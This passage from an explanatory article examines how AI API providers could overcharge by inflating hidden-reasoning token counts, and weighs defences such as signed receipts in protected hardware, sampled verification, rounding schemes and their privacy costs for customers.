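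The flaw is that each bet's result multiplies the stake. Suppose the auditor loses 10% of the stake on each of nine bets, then doubles it on the tenth. The gains and losses add up to +10%, but the stake has fallen to about 0.77 of its starting value. Hoque and colleagues exploited this by understating nine counts out of ten by 41 tokens and overstating the tenth by 10,000. The provider came out 50.85% ahead over 1,000 requests, and the audit never raised an alarm.

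However, a customer with individual records could catch this without statistics. The figures imply that the honest counts averaged about 1,900 tokens, so a typical inflated one would be about 11,900. An English text of 1,900 tokens has only about 7,600 characters, and a text can't have more tokens than characters. Counts rounded to the nearest 1,000 would still reveal the problem, but a monthly total would reveal it less clearly, because the provider could blame a 51% excess on how its software splits text.

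### Metering in protected hardware

Hoque and colleagues conclude that an audit can't guarantee honest billing if its evidence comes from the provider. The strongest defence they propose is a program that counts the tokens and signs a receipt for each request. It runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields the program from the machine's owner.

This would stop a provider from lying about how visible text splits into tokens, but it wouldn't prove that a model generated the hidden reasoning. A provider could generate 1,000 tokens of reasoning, add 1,000 tokens of filler and send all 2,000 to the protected counter. The receipt would be valid and the count correct, even though half the tokens were filler. Ruling this out requires hardware attestation of the model's whole computation or a mathematical proof of it. Hoque and colleagues discuss both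 options but didn't build either.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype called TokenProv. It links each receipt to the request, the model and the final bill, so a gateway can't charge for one call twice and leave out another. When the provider only signed the receipts, the system kept 94.4% to 107.4% of its normal throughput and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. A signature proves only that the provider stands by its figure. For stronger assurance, TokenProv can use protected hardware or have the provider commit to its evidence and produce a proof if an auditor asks.

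In a test of eight calls, postponing the proofs reduced the processing time from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. Those proofs were limited in scope, so the test doesn't show how long it would take to prove all of a large model's reasoning. Even with full proofs, TokenProv wouldn't detect unnecessary calls within the customer's limits.

Another option is to check only a sample of requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduced throughput by less than 1%, although checking a request took hundreds of times longer than generating the answer. If an auditor could reliably check a random 1% of requests, then after 300 requests it would have a 95% chance of having caught a provider that padded every answer. If the provider padded one answer in ten, this would take about 3,000 requests. The customer wouldn't need exact counts in either case.

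### Gemini's missing thoughts

In 2026, a study of Google's Gemini models found a gap that looks like overcharging at first. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared the reported number of thinking tokens with the length of the thoughts that Gemini returned. They estimated the latter from the number of words. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require four steps of reasoning:

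| Requested thinking budget | Reported thinking tokens | Visible thoughts, in estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 177 |
| 1,000 | 637 | 354 |
| 10,000 | 1,687 | 359 |

With the largest budget, the reported count was 4.7 times the visible length. Tran and Kiela call the counts "highly inflated" and suggest that Google may be counting reasoning that never appears in the text.

The innocent explanation is that the visible text is only a summary. Hoque and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5's visible thoughts this way, and the first row of the table supports it. If the visible text were a transcript and Google were padding the count, the reported reasoning should be longer than the visible text, but with the smallest budget it was about half as long. A summary can easily stay about the same length while the reasoning behind it grows.

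This is weak evidence of overcharging, but a customer can't rule overcharging out, because long reasoning and padded reasoning could have the same summary.

### What rounding up costs

Suppose a provider rounds every output count up to the next multiple of 64 and charges for the result. The customer pays for 0 to 63 extra tokens per request, or about 32 on average:

| Typical length of an answer | Average extra tokens | Extra cost |
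|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 32 | 32% |
| 1,000 tokens | 32 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 tokens | 32 | 0.3% |

At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the output for a million short answers of about 100 tokens each would cost $6,600 instead of $5,000. A company that uses a model to sort support emails would notice the increase, but one that pays mostly for long reasoning would not.

Rounding does little to help a dishonest provider overcharge if the customer can recount the text. When counts are rounded up to a multiple of 64, an answer of 100 tokens has to appear as 128. If the provider secretly adds 20 tokens, the charge stays the same, and if it adds 30, the record shows 192, which the customer can see is wrong. With hidden reasoning, the customer couldn't verify the count anyway, and rounding adds at most 63 tokens of uncertainty.

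Rounding up, though, looks just like a small overcharge on nearly every request, so an automatic statistical audit would eventually flag an honest provider unless the auditor rounded its own estimates the same way.

### Designs that might serve both aims

A provider could avoid the surcharge by rounding individual records but charging for the exact total over each billing period. After 1,000 requests, the sum of the rounded-up records should exceed the exact total by about 31,500 tokens, give or take 1,200. By subtracting 31,500 from that sum, the customer could check the total to within about 1.2% if the answers average 100 tokens, or about 0.01% if they average 10,000. This would reveal a total that doesn't match the records, but not whether the provider had inflated both.

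This design hides the exact length of most individual requests from colleagues who see only the records. It still exposes a user's habits, because totals keep some information about topics, as Chen found. Customers can still investigate the provider by subtracting running totals or averaging over many identical requests.

Another design shows exact figures only to the account owner. The owner can check the bill as well as before, and other members of the organisation can no longer see their colleagues' records. But the owner can still use exact figures to infer the provider's secrets. At a company, the owner is also usually the employer, whose administrators may be the people an employee wants to hide their records from. The provider could instead show each employee their own exact figures and the employer only totals, but the employer would then need the employees' help to check a suspicious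 charge.

Signed receipts prevent a gateway from altering or reusing a figure without detection, but they don't make the figure less revealing. A TokenProv receipt contains the charge and exact counts of newly processed input, cached input, cache writes, reasoning and output. Anyone who can read it can learn about cache hits, the length of hidden reasoning and, with enough receipts, a user's habits. Some proposals would record even more, such as *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that work together. It ties each usage record to a particular agent, with the model, the time and the chain of agents that delegated the task. This helps a company assign costs to the right person, but would also help an administrator find out what that person is working on.

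The provider could give exact receipts only to an independent auditor, and give the customer rounded records, an exact total and the auditor's verdict. This would keep exact individual counts from colleagues and the employer, but they could still infer some information from the total. The auditor would also hold a detailed log of many companies' requests, and customers would have to trust the auditor. For hidden reasoning, customers would lose very little, because they can't verify an exact count and so can't use it to check the charge.
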